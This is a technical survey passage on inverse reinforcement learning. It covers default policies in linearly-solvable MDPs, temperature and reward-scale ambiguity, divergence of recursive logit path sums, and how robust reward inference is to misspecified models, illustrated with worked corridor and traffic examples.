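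In control as inference, the default is a prior over actions, which habit can supply. The idea that the default reflects a limit on information processing also explains why a demonstrator would stay near it even if her muscles could do otherwise. In Ortega and Braun's theory, a decision-maker starts with prior behaviour and needs computation to change it. They note that z iteration is a special case of their theory, but in their theory the randomness comes from the agent's limited computation, even if the environment is deterministic, whereas in Todorov's problems it comes from the passive dynamics of the environment.

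Ortega and Braun support this with a model of search in which an agent draws options at random from her prior and keeps the best one so far. If a good and a bad option are equally likely on each draw, she ends up with the good one 50 per cent of the time after one draw, 75 per cent after two and 87.5 per cent after three. The odds are 1, 3 and 7 to one, and they roughly double with each further draw. In the exponential choice rule, raising the weight on reward by a fixed amount also multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so the weight corresponds to the number of draws. Ortega and Braun prove that the distributions produced by search and by the exponential rule become exponentially close as the number of draws grows. In one of their examples, with ten possible values and a small charge per draw, it is best to stop at 35 draws. The agent doesn't need to calculate when to stop, which would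 be harder than the original decision, because she can search until her time runs out.

In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani compare sequences of decisions to the codes engineers use in communication, and use Shannon's information measures to describe how information flows between an organism and its environment. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) groups this chapter with Ortega and Braun's work as models of bounded agents that trade utility against information.

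Experiments could help to separate these interpretations. If the default reflects limited thought, giving the demonstrator more time to think should move her behaviour away from it, but the extra time should not change a default that comes from physics, such as the effect of gravity on a pendulum. If the default is a habit, it should persist for a while after the reason for it has gone. A single record of behaviour under constant conditions provides none of this evidence.

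### Linear reinforcement learning

*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) proposes the LMDP as a model of decision-making in the brain. It treats the control cost as part of an approximation that makes planning easier, not as a measure of energy use. Piray and Daw ask how people and animals can change their plans quickly and still be prone to habits.

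On their account, the brain stores a *default representation*, a table of how close states are to one another under the default policy, allowing for the costs along the way. Multiplying this table by the default probabilities of stepping into each goal gives the desirability of every state for every goal. To plan for new rewards, the agent weights these desirabilities by the exponentiated rewards of the goals and adds them up. Suppose that, in the corridor with an exit at each end, the reward at the left exit falls from zero to −5. The probability that the agent in A takes that exit on the next step then falls from 75 to 2.5 per cent, and the agent can work this out without walking the corridor again.

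Piray and Daw compared several of their simulations with published findings. In one classic experiment, rats explored a maze with two rewarding end-boxes and then received shocks in one of them. On their next run the rats avoided the path to that box, and so did the model. The model also solved a task in which a new reward should change a later choice and therefore an earlier one. People often solve this task, but a model that stores where its old policy led does not. When a barrier blocked a path, Piray and Daw's model found the detour after a small correction to the table. All these simulations used a uniform default.

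One model of habits lets the default policy drift slowly towards the agent's own behaviour. After 1,000 practice episodes in a simulated house with four rooms, the agent did better than one with a uniform default policy if the goal moved within the same room. If the goal moved to another room, the agent did worse, because it tended to enter the old room first. The simulation shows what the model can do, but its results were not compared with human or animal data.

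The comparison with data is closer for cognitive control, the ability to override an automatic response. In the Stroop task, people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word is more automatic, so people make errors, but they make fewer when correct answers earn money. Piray and Daw gave colour naming a default probability of 0.2, so naming the colour every time has a control cost of log 5, or about 1.6, compared with 0.2 for reading the word every time. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the model's errors, as it did for the 20 participants in the original experiment.

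The model also reproduces Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. Rats that have learned to associate a signal with a certain food press the lever for that food more often when the signal appears, even though the signal has no bearing on what the lever delivers. They do this even when they are full. In the simulation, the signal raised the default probability of the corresponding outcome from 1/3 to 1/2. Since the optimal policy equals the default when there is no reward, the bias remains when the food has lost its value.

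The default changes from one explanation to the next, which weakens this evidence. It is uniform for replanning, learned for habits, and set by hand for the Stroop task and the signals. Piray and Daw cite recordings from grid cells, neurons that fire in a regular pattern across space, as evidence for a stable default. The pattern changed when walls forced rats to run back and forth through an open space, but not when the rats learned to run the same route without walls. This fits a stable default well, but the account of habits requires a default that follows behaviour. Piray and Daw reconcile the two by assuming that the default changes slowly, but they do not measure it in one task and use it to predict results in another. They also acknowledge that the biases follow from the control cost alone and would appear in models that do no planning.

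The model also makes the error described earlier of planning as if it could control chance outcomes. As a result, in one simulated task it chooses a path that ends in a gamble between 10 and −10 over a path with a higher average reward. Piray and Daw knew of no test of whether people do the same.

Their Stroop example shows how the assumed default would affect the inferred reward. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 2 and a wrong one has zero. With a default probability of 0.2 for colour naming, the model answers correctly 65 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a uniform default infers a reward difference of only 0.6, because he mistakes part of the automatic tendency to read for a lack of interest in the reward. He could detect the error by varying the reward. If both answers had the same reward, his model would predict 50 per cent correct answers, while theirs would predict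 20 per cent.

### Computing the default from action costs

Sometimes the observer has a list of the demonstrator's actions and knows what each action does. Todorov's method for turning such a problem into an LMDP needs all the costs in advance, but Dvijotham and Todorov's inverse version needs less. It assumes that the cost is a sum s(x) + e(a), in which the state cost s(x) is unknown and the action cost e(a) is known. For each state x, one looks for passive dynamics p(x'|x) and an LMDP state cost q(x) such that, for every action a,

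s(x) + e(a) = q(x) + Σ p(x'|x,a) log[ p(x'|x,a) / p(x'|x) ].

If k states can follow x, the unknowns are the k logarithms log p(x'|x) and the difference s(x) − q(x). With k actions there are k linear equations, and the last condition is that the passive probabilities add up to one. The observer then runs OptV with these passive dynamics and adds the difference to the resulting q(x) to get s(x).

Suppose there are two actions, forward and back, each of which works nine times out of ten and otherwise has the opposite effect. If both are free, the passive probabilities are 1/2 each. Either action then has a KL cost of 0.37, so the LMDP state cost must be 0.37 below s(x) to offset it. If going forward costs 1 and going back is free, the passive probability of moving forward drops to 22 per cent and the state cost is only 0.05 below s(x). When every action always works and leads to a different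 state, p(x'|x) is proportional to exp(−e(a)) for the action that leads to x'. The embedding thus represents costly actions as unlikely ones, so an observer who wants to learn how much the demonstrator dislikes effort has to specify that dislike in advance.

Todorov points out that passive dynamics generally cannot match the action costs exactly if there are more actions than possible next states, though he considers this case unlikely in practice. It may be more likely in human affairs, since someone who wants a yes or a no from a colleague can telephone, write or visit, which gives three actions but only two next states. With fewer actions than next states, many passive dynamics match the costs, and the observer has to choose among them.

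Even a perfect match of costs does not guarantee the right answer, because the LMDP controller may choose a 99 per cent chance of moving forward when no action on the list achieves more than 90 per cent. Dvijotham and Todorov state that they have no guarantee for the recovered solution and rely on their grid experiment. In Todorov's machine-repair test, the approximate values accounted for 99.3 per cent of the variance in the correct ones. This result supports the forward version but is little evidence for the inverse version, because all the costs were known.

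### Estimating the default and the costs together

The remaining option is to learn the passive dynamics p from the same data as the costs, which Dvijotham and Todorov suggest as future work. The likelihood would then keep the term log p(x'|x), which OptV drops, and they add that the observer would need some regularising assumptions about p.

He would need them because maximum likelihood alone accepts a trivial solution. No model can fit a set of transitions better than their own observed frequencies, and the observer can reproduce these exactly by using them as the default and setting every cost to zero. Many other solutions fit equally well. Take any positive function h(x) that equals 1 at the goals, and let H(x) be the average of h over the next states under p. Replace

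- p(x'|x) with p(x'|x) h(x') / H(x)
- q(x) with q(x) + log h(x) − log H(x).

The desirability becomes z(x)/h(x), and the optimal law stays the same. The rows of the corridor table are examples. Choosing h = z gives the last row, in which all costs are zero.

Behaviour can still rule out some defaults. Suppose two states both lead to C or D, and the demonstrator chooses C over D with odds of six to one in the first state and two to one in the second. In an LMDP, these odds are the default odds multiplied by z(C)/z(D), which is the same in both states. The default odds must therefore differ by a factor of three, so a uniform default is wrong. But these choices don't determine whether the default odds are three to one and one to one, or six to one and two to one.

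If the observer records the same demonstrator in several tasks with shared passive dynamics, he can determine the differences in state cost between tasks by the calculation for habits above, without knowing p. But the freedom described above remains, because the same h works for every task. To determine the costs themselves, he needs outside information about the passive dynamics. He could measure the physics, or watch the demonstrator when she is indifferent to the outcomes, but the second option requires him to know already that she is indifferent.

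## Reward scale, temperature and bounds

After choosing the passive dynamics, the observer still has to choose a unit for the costs. The calculations so far have assumed that each unit of KL divergence adds one unit to the demonstrator's cost. Suppose it adds τ units instead, so that a step costs q(x) + τ KL. Dividing all her costs by τ leaves the optimal control law unchanged and gives an ordinary LMDP with state cost q(x)/τ. The observer can therefore infer only the quotient q(x)/τ from her behaviour, not τ itself. The number τ is called the *temperature*. In control as inference, it divides the reward before exponentiation, with the same effect.

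### Caring more or erring less

Suppose the costs of A and B in the corridor double from log 2 to log 4. Then exp(−q) = 1/4, and the linear equations give z(A) = 1/55 and z(B) = 7/55. The probability of moving from A to B rises from 0.75 to 0.875, and that of moving from B to G rises from 0.917 to 0.982. Keeping the costs at log 2 and lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/2 gives the same probabilities. If a second demonstrator moves with these higher probabilities, an observer can't tell whether she dislikes the corridor twice as much as the first demonstrator, or dislikes it equally and errs less.

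Levine points out that a temperature adds no generality to control as inference, because one can always multiply the reward by the inverse temperature instead. He still finds it useful because it shows how the model approaches ordinary optimal control as the temperature goes to zero.

The same ambiguity appears wherever researchers use the exponential choice rule. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers players' payoffs in competitive games, notes that a very rational player with little at stake behaves like an erratic player with a lot at stake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that a single demonstrator's choices identify r/τ but not τ itself. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) concludes that claims about the right temperature are meaningless unless the scale of the reward is fixed.

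One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. Developers fit a reward to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the model to maximise this reward minus a coefficient times the KL divergence from its earlier behaviour. Doubling the fitted reward has the same effect as halving the coefficient, so only their ratio matters.

The ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to predict the same demonstrator on a new map with the same kinds of cost, because every combination of costs and temperature with the right ratio gives the same predictions. It becomes a problem when the observer combines the demonstrator's costs with something measured in other units, such as a price or another person's costs.

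### Finding a unit

Rewards can be measured in money when people choose between allocations with known payments, as in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025). The inverse temperature multiplies both the payments and the unknown costs, so one can infer a person's temperature in units of money from how payments affect her choices.

In the jam, the driver took the exit with odds of nine to one, so taking it was worth log 9, or 2.20, more to her than staying, in units of her temperature. Suppose the city charges 2 euros to use the exit, and her odds fall to three to one. The toll has reduced the difference by log 3, or 1.10, which is 0.55 per euro. Her temperature is therefore 1/0.55 = 1.82 euros, and avoiding the jam was worth 2.20/0.55 = 4 euros to her.

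Transport researchers calculate the value of travel time similarly, by comparing the effects of time and money on route choice. Tran and colleagues caution that this requires a normalised scale and exogeneity, meaning that times and prices must be unrelated to unobserved reasons for the choice. If the city charges the toll only when the back streets are flooded, the fall in the driver's odds reflects both the flood and the 2 euros.

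The observer needs a change whose size he knows in some unit. Merely raising the stakes is not enough, because if everything in the jam mattered twice as much to her, the logarithm of her odds would double at any temperature. Alternatively, he can ask her to act on a reward he has chosen and measure how reliably she does so.

Comparing or adding rewards across people requires such evidence for each person. Suppose two colleagues share a car. One chooses the motorway with odds of nine to one, and the other chooses the back streets with odds of 19 to one. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 for both infers reward differences of 2.20 and 2.94, so the back streets have the higher total reward. But if the first colleague's temperature is twice the second's, the differences are 4.39 and 2.94 in the second colleague's units, and the motorway has the higher total. The same observed trips are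 consistent with both assumptions.

With a toll, he could express both preferences in euros. Treating a euro as equally important to a rich and a poor colleague would be a further assumption, which their choices on the road do not test.

The problem also arises when several demonstrators share the same reward but differ in how reliably they follow it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard maximum entropy approach in which the observer first assigns each demonstrator a temperature, for example based on how suboptimal he thinks she is, and then fits only the reward. Multiplying all the temperatures by the same number only rescales the fitted reward, but an error in their ratio changes the trade-offs in that reward.

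Suppose that, for two drivers, the motorway gives 2 more reward than the back streets, and a toll reduces the reward by 4. An observer learns about the motorway from a careful driver with temperature 1, and about the toll from a careless driver with temperature 4. If he assumes that both have temperature 1, he estimates that the toll reduces the reward by only 1. He then concludes that a motorway with a toll is better than the back streets by 1, when it is actually worse by 2.

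### Demonstrators who never miss

The drivers' mistakes have been useful so far because their frequency reveals how large a preference is relative to the temperature. Suppose instead that the driver takes the exit in all twenty jams. If d is the difference between the two rewards, in units of the temperature, the likelihood of this record is

[1 / (1 + exp(−d))]²⁰.

The likelihood is about 0.874 for d = 5 and 0.999 for d = 10. It keeps rising with d, so no finite d maximises it. The same happens in any *separable* data set, meaning one where some reward ranks every observed choice above all its alternatives. Scaling up that reward always increases the likelihood.

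Mistakes elsewhere do not always help, as in the corridor record with three waits in A but no returns from B.

In practice a *regulariser* stops the growth. This is a penalty on large rewards, often λd²/2, which is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior over d with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The observer then maximises the log-likelihood minus the penalty. For the driver, this gives:

| λ | Estimated d, 20 exits in 20 jams | Estimated d, 18 exits in 20 jams |
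|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 5.83 | 2.19 |

If the record contains two mistakes, the estimate settles near log 9 as the penalty weight λ decreases. The estimate instead grows by nearly 2 with each tenfold reduction in λ when there are no mistakes. In that case, the data show that she prefers the exit, but λ determines the size of the estimated preference.

The same problem arises in methods without an explicit penalty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* estimates the probability of each action with an ordinary classifier, then computes rewards from the logarithms of these probabilities. The logarithm is unstable near zero, so the paper suggests clipping, which replaces very small probabilities with a fixed minimum. If the minimum is 0.01, a driver who never stays in the jam appears to prefer the exit by log 99,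 or 4.6. If it is 0.001, the apparent preference is log 999, or 6.9.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) includes a proposition that if the human always chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate whatever temperature the observer assumes. This would remove the difficulty, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice probability. Suppose the driver always takes the exit, and the observer considers only two rewards, under which the exit is better by 1 or by 2. At a temperature of 1, each choice of the exit has probability 0.73 under the first reward and 0.88 under the second, so the likelihood is higher for the second reward even if the first is true. The two probabilities become equal only in the limit, as the temperature goes to infinity (both approach 1/2) or to zero (both approach 1).

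A demonstrator who never makes mistakes appears to have stronger preferences than she does. This doesn't matter if the observer only wants to know which option she prefers, but it can distort trade-offs between something she always gets right and something she sometimes gets wrong.

### Rewards above zero

Changing the temperature or the reward scale multiplies the reward by a constant. Adding a constant to the reward raises a different problem. The optimality variable O_t is true with probability exp(r), which cannot exceed one, so the reward r cannot be above zero.

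Levine replies that one can either subtract the largest possible reward from every reward, which he says gives an exactly equivalent reward, or use exp(r) as an unnormalised weight, as described earlier.

If every trajectory has the same number of steps T, subtracting a constant b from each reward does not change the trajectory distribution. The subtraction multiplies every trajectory's weight by exp(−bT), which cancels when the weights are normalized. If trajectories differ in length, this factor differs between them and does not cancel.

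Suppose a traveller can reach a destination by a path of two steps with a reward of 1 each, or by a path of four steps with a reward of ½ each. Both returns are 2, so with equal prior weights the odds are even. Subtracting the largest reward, 1, from every step changes the return to 0 on the short path and −2 on the long one, so the odds become exp(2), or about 7.4 to one, in favour of the short path.

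The odds become even again if we pad the short path with two steps of waiting at the destination and subtract 1 from the reward at those steps too, because both returns are then −2. This padding requires a fixed final time, which first-exit problems such as the corridor do not have.

An observer must therefore also learn the constant per step. The lengths of the demonstrated trips carry information about it. Adjusting a fitted reward afterwards to make exp(r) a probability would change his predictions.

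Levine's second reply is to treat the exponentiated reward as an unnormalized weight instead of a probability, so rewards can be positive. The odds at the fork stay the same because the rewards don't change. However, the weights can add up to infinity, in which case they can't be normalized into a probability distribution.

### When the sum over paths diverges

MaxEnt IRL and recursive logit both divide the weight of a path by the sum of the weights of all paths. A network with cycles has infinitely many paths, since a traveller can go round a block any number of times. The sum is finite only if the weights shrink faster than the number of paths grows.

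In the corridor, the numbers of paths with two, three, four and more steps are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. Each number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it, so the count grows by a factor of about 1.618 per step. If each step in A or B costs c, a path of n steps has weight exp(−cn). The sum therefore converges only if exp(−c) × 1.618 is below 1, which requires c to be above log 1.618, or 0.481. With w = exp(−c), it equals

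Z(A) = w² / (1 − w − w²).

At a cost of log 4, trips take about 2.5 steps on average, as in the original LMDP. At a cost of 0.5, just above the threshold, they average 54 steps. At 0.4, the sum of path weights is infinite. If a program adds up the paths, the total grows without bound, but a program that solves the linear equations returns Z(A) = −3.8 without raising an error. This value is meaningless because a sum of positive weights cannot be negative.

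An LMDP on the same graph works for any state cost of at least zero, because its passive probabilities add up to at most 1 over all the paths that reach the goal, and the factors exp(−q) cannot increase that sum. Normalising the passive dynamics makes the LMDP cost of A and B lower than their MaxEnt cost by log 2, so the MaxEnt threshold of 0.481 corresponds to an LMDP threshold of −0.21. An LMDP would therefore also fail in this corridor if a state gave the demonstrator a reward of more than 0.21 per visit.

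Transport researchers have studied this problem most closely, because they usually model ordinary trips without discounting. Mai and Frejinger (2022), in *Undiscounted Recursive Path Choice Models*, proved that the Bellman equation of recursive logit is a contraction under certain assumptions on the parameters. Each backward pass then brings any two guesses closer together, so repeating it converges to the unique solution. Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, states that their condition requires the weights of the links leaving each state to sum to less than 1.

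In the corridor, this means 2 exp(−c) must be below 1, so c must exceed log 2, or 0.693. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the sum over paths converges whenever c exceeds 0.481. The exact requirement is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights be below 1 in absolute value. But the stricter condition is easy to check state by state. If costs depend only on the current state and k links leave it, k exp(−c) is below 1 exactly when c − log k is positive, and c − log k is the state cost of the corresponding LMDP with uniform passive dynamics.

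Mai and Frejinger also found that the guarantee fails for nested recursive logit, where the Bellman equation is not a contraction. On two real data sets, their least squares method outperformed two versions of value iteration.

In the corridor, the best-fitting c lies in the safe region. It makes the predicted average trip length equal to the observed one, and since the predicted length goes to infinity as c approaches 0.481, any finite observed length gives a c above that threshold. The search for c can still fail, because the fitting program has to evaluate the likelihood at every guess. Oyama points out that intermediate guesses may have no valid value function even if both the starting point and the true parameters do.

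Researchers have usually tried to avoid this by including only unpleasant attributes, such as travel time, and by adding a large fixed penalty for U-turns. Neither precaution guarantees that the sum converges. In the corridor with c = 0.4, it diverges even though every step has a cost. The precautions also keep researchers from studying questions that planners care about, such as whether pedestrians go out of their way to walk along green streets. If greenery makes a step rewarding, each lap of a park can increase a path's weight.

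Oyama solves this by limiting the number of steps. His method, developed with Hato, treats being at a place after three steps as a different state from being there after four, and removes every state from which the traveller could no longer reach the destination within the limit. The remaining paths are finite in number, so the sum always exists. In a simulated test, the method recovered the true parameters from any initial values, while ordinary recursive logit had numerical problems. With GPS data from pedestrians in a city centre, it estimated a positive effect of street greenery where the ordinary model failed. It also fitted and predicted the routes better, which Oyama attributes to excluding long detours and repeated loops.

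However, the choice of limit affects the predicted behaviour. If steps in the corridor have zero cost, all paths have equal weight and most of them are nearly as long as the limit allows. The average predicted trip takes 8.5 steps with a limit of ten, and about 18.4 with a limit of twenty. Oyama recommends choosing the limit from the detours in the observed trips. This is sensible, but below the threshold the limit, and not just the costs, then controls how long the predicted trips are.

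A discount factor below 1 would also make the Bellman equation a contraction. Oyama considers heavy discounting unlikely on ordinary road networks, and it would make the equation nonlinear. Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, instead make the Bellman equation a constraint on the estimation problem. The usual algorithm solves the equation again for each guess at the parameters, which they describe as computationally demanding and prone to numerical instability.

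### Experiments with the wrong temperature

Assuming the wrong temperature does no harm when an observer looks at a single demonstrator and lets the reward take any size, because the error only rescales the inferred reward. The experiments that find harm restrict the reward's size with a prior or a normalisation, so rescaling can't compensate for the wrong temperature.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person guiding a robot across a grid of 10 by 10 squares in four colours. The reward for each colour is unknown, but the vector of four rewards always has length 1. The simulated person has a *rationality coefficient* β, which is one divided by the temperature. The robot learns from demonstrations, choices between two trajectories, or the moment when the person presses an emergency stop.

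The experiment compared three robots. The default robot assumes β = 1. The fitted robot uses the β that best explains calibration feedback, which the person gives five times for each of four known rewards. The oracle robot knows the true β. Each robot then receives five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward and optimises the mean of its posterior distribution over 1,000 candidate rewards. Its regret is the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that it fails to obtain.

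Calibration was accurate, with an average error in β of about 0.05 for each type of feedback. The fitted robot did about as well as the oracle. The default robot did much worse when the person was noisier than it assumed, but only slightly worse when she was more reliable.

Overestimating β does harm because the robot treats the person's mistakes as stronger evidence than they are. Suppose the person makes one choice that is worse than the best option by 2. The probability of this choice under the true reward is at most exp(−2β), which is 0.14 if the robot assumes β = 1 and 0.00005 if it assumes β = 5. In the second case, this one mistake nearly rules out the true reward. A robot that underestimates β learns more slowly and stays closer to its prior, but one mistake can't mislead it so badly.

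Whether underestimating β is safe depends on how error is measured. When Ghosal and colleagues compared the inferred reward with the true one value by value, underestimating β increased the error. They suggest that the rewards may differ by a constant that leaves behaviour unchanged. A difference in scale may also contribute, because a robot that underestimates β averages over many different candidate reward vectors, and the average of vectors of length 1 that point in different directions is shorter than 1. Shrinking a reward does not change which policy is optimal, so this error does not affect regret, but it would matter if one person's reward were added to another's.

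*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar asymmetry with a different algorithm. In grid worlds, it varied both the true and the assumed β across four values, chosen to produce behaviour ranging from random to optimal. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality was better than overestimating it. The choice of β explained more of the variation in results as the number of demonstrations grew.

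Calibration also helped when the simulated person did not follow the exponential rule at any temperature. In one test, she gave too little weight to the future and too much to extreme rewards.

| Robot | Regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Default, β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Fitted β | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Exact model of the biases | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Fitting the temperature removed most of the regret here, although the standard errors are too large to tell the last two rows apart. It did not help with every bias, and it failed when the person was over-optimistic.

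The assumed temperature also affects which kind of feedback a robot asks for. In the simulations of Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback from a reliable person, but choices between two trajectories were more informative from a noisy one. A noisy demonstrator may produce any of a large number of trajectories, most of which reveal little about her reward, whereas the robot can choose two trajectories that differ in exactly the respect it is asking about. When the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, a robot that assumed 1 for all of them did worse mainly because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback. In a second case, where the robot overestimated every β and demonstrations were the most reliable, misinterpreting the feedback did more harm.

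Ghosal and colleagues tested only seven real people. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards, and the controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. For demonstrations, the fitted value worked better than β = 1, and the improvement was larger when the robot could choose its questions. For comparisons it made little difference, because the participants answered almost perfectly.

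The calibration phase relies on people adopting a reward that someone else gives them, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult outside the laboratory. Even when a person does adopt it, calibration measures how reliably she pursues assigned points. Applying the same β to her own preferences requires assuming that a unit of her own reward affects her choices as much as a point does.

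Recent work still often takes the temperature as given. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies an inferred reward to a new control problem, assumes a known temperature and calls this a common convention. It warns that a wrong value may harm both the recovered reward and performance on the new problem, and proposes learning the temperature together with the reward as future work. As argued above, demonstrations alone determine only the quotient of reward and temperature, so learning both would also require a fixed reward scale or some outside measurement.

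Some methods vary the temperature within a single data set. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for comparisons where a cognitive bias is expected. At β = 0, each option has probability 1/2 whatever the reward, so the comparison has no influence on the fit. Values between 0 and the usual β reduce the comparison's influence without removing it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives every feature of the reward its own β. The person first demonstrates a task without guidance, then again after the robot has asked her to attend to features she seemed to neglect. Both sets share one reward, but in the second set the requested features have a high β and the others a low one. This can stop the robot from concluding that she doesn't care about a feature she merely overlooked. It also makes the choice of β matter more. If each feature's β multiplies its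 weight in the reward, the data determine only the product of the two, so the assumed β values affect the inferred trade-offs between features as well as the overall scale of the reward.

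## Demonstrators who do not fit the model

The temperature sets how often the model predicts mistakes, but the model also makes two assumptions about those mistakes. First, at any temperature, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Second, once the observer knows the demonstrator's reward and current state, her past mistakes don't help him predict her next one. People violate both assumptions. A distracted driver may miss an important exit as easily as a trivial one, and a driver who has never heard of a short cut will miss it every day. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that data from real people differ observably from data generated by the standard models. How much this matters depends on how the mismatch affects the inferred reward.

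### Which departures do no harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Suppose the demonstrator has true reward R* and follows the policy g(R*), but the observer assumes a different function f. With unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward R' for which f(R') = g(R*), so the wrong model fits the behaviour perfectly. The model f is *robust* to g if, for every possible R*, every such R' is close enough to R*. Robustness also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, and that the observer can identify the reward closely enough when f is the correct model.

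R' can be "close enough" to R* by either of two standards. The looser standard requires them to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if whoever uses the reward can't achieve the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

| Observer's model | Departures that leave the optimal policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
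|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Action-based, exp(βQ*) | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong temperature only |

The action-based model, which Skalse and Abate call Boltzmann-rational, tolerates the most departure from its assumptions under the looser standard. Suppose a driver takes the best of three roads 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time, because her attention sometimes lapses. Her true reward is 1 lower on one of these roads than on the best road, and 10 lower on the other. The observer infers that the reward is lower by log 8, or about 2.1, on both. He has identified the best road correctly, but if it closes, the reward he inferred gives no reason to prefer the slightly worse road to the much worse one.

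Inference with the action-based model can fail when the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, because she may favour a worse action that leaves more options open. At the fork with one road on the left and four on the right, she turns right 71 per cent of the time even if each right-hand road is worse by 0.5. An observer using the action-based model wrongly concludes that turning right is better. An observer using the maximum causal entropy model can likewise misread a demonstrator who follows the action-based model, so neither model is a safe substitute for the other.

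### Small errors with large effects

The observer also needs the demonstrator's discount factor and the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a wrong value for either removes the guarantee of correct optimal policies, but they presumed that a nearly correct value would give similar policies. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that it may not.

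Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards by removing from each whatever does not affect the ranking of policies, scaling the remainders to length 1, and taking half the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For almost all pairs of rewards, it is close to 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible unless the demonstrator's actions have no effect on where she goes.

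In their example, a traveller can go straight to her destination or stop on the way. Suppose the direct trip has a reward of 0, and the detour has a reward of 90.5 on its first leg and −100 on its second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 90.5 − 0.9 × 100 = 0.5, so she prefers it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 can explain the same preference with rewards of 89.5 and −100, since 89.5 − 0.89 × 100 is also 0.5. But at her actual discount factor, those rewards make the detour worth −0.5, which is worse than the direct trip.

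The mistake requires large rewards that almost cancel. The observer could also have explained her choice with rewards of 0.5 and 0, which favour the detour at both discount factors. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as worst-case, meaning that a single misleading pair of rewards is enough to rule out robustness. Restricting the possible rewards may remove such pairs. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. An observer who looks for simple rewards is therefore safer than in the worst case, provided that the demonstrator's own reward is simple.

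A similar theorem covers the transition probabilities, and Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a grid whose floor may be slippery. On a dry floor, a step to the right always moves the demonstrator straight right. On a slippery floor, it moves her straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose her reward is −1 for moving straight right, 2 for moving diagonally right, and the negatives of these for the corresponding moves to the left. On the slippery floor, a step to the right earns (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, so she keeps stepping right. An observer who sees only her choices and believes the floor is dry concludes that she likes moving straight right, when she actually dislikes it. A real observer would notice the diagonal moves, but he could easily overlook a smaller error in his transition probabilities.

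Skalse and Abate leave LMDPs to future work. Both examples above attach rewards to particular moves, which an LMDP does not allow, so the costs inferred with an LMDP may be less sensitive to small errors. In the corridor, if the observer sets the default probability of moving forward to 0.51 instead of 0.5, he infers costs of 0.67 for A and 0.71 for B instead of 0.69 for each. This small error has a small effect, but one example does not prove that small errors always do.

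The 2024 paper also considers small changes in the demonstrator's behaviour. A driver who prefers the exit by 0.01 takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who prefers staying in the jam by 0.01 takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer would need to see about 150,000 jams to tell these opposite preferences apart with confidence. Requiring rewards to have a certain size does not help, because shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward has this weakness. In practice it seems less serious than the other two, since a nearly indifferent demonstrator reveals little about her preferences under any model, and an observer who calculates his margin of error will notice that the data are inconclusive.

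### Many similar options

The theorems describe what could go wrong, but it takes experiments to find out how people actually depart from the model. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested a choice similar to the fork. They asked 80 online participants to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid, and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw one good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5 per cent of that group chose left. The other group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, which were similar to the first right-hand path and equally long.

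| | Share choosing left with three paths on the right |
|---|---|
| Observed | 41% |
| Exponentiated-return model | 23% |
| LESS | 47.5% |

Bobu and colleagues propose LESS, a model that divides the exponentiated return of each trajectory by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are, so three near-copies count roughly as one. This resembles the path-size corrections in transport research, but LESS measures similarity by the trajectories' features rather than by shared links.

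The second group had only 37 people, so a 95 per cent interval for the observed share runs from about 25 to 56 per cent. The interval narrowly excludes the standard model's prediction and easily includes LESS's prediction. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

An observer who applied the standard model to the second group would infer that each right-hand path is worse than the left one by 0.72. The first group's choices imply that the right-hand path is better by 0.10. The difference arises almost entirely because the model counts similar paths as separate options.

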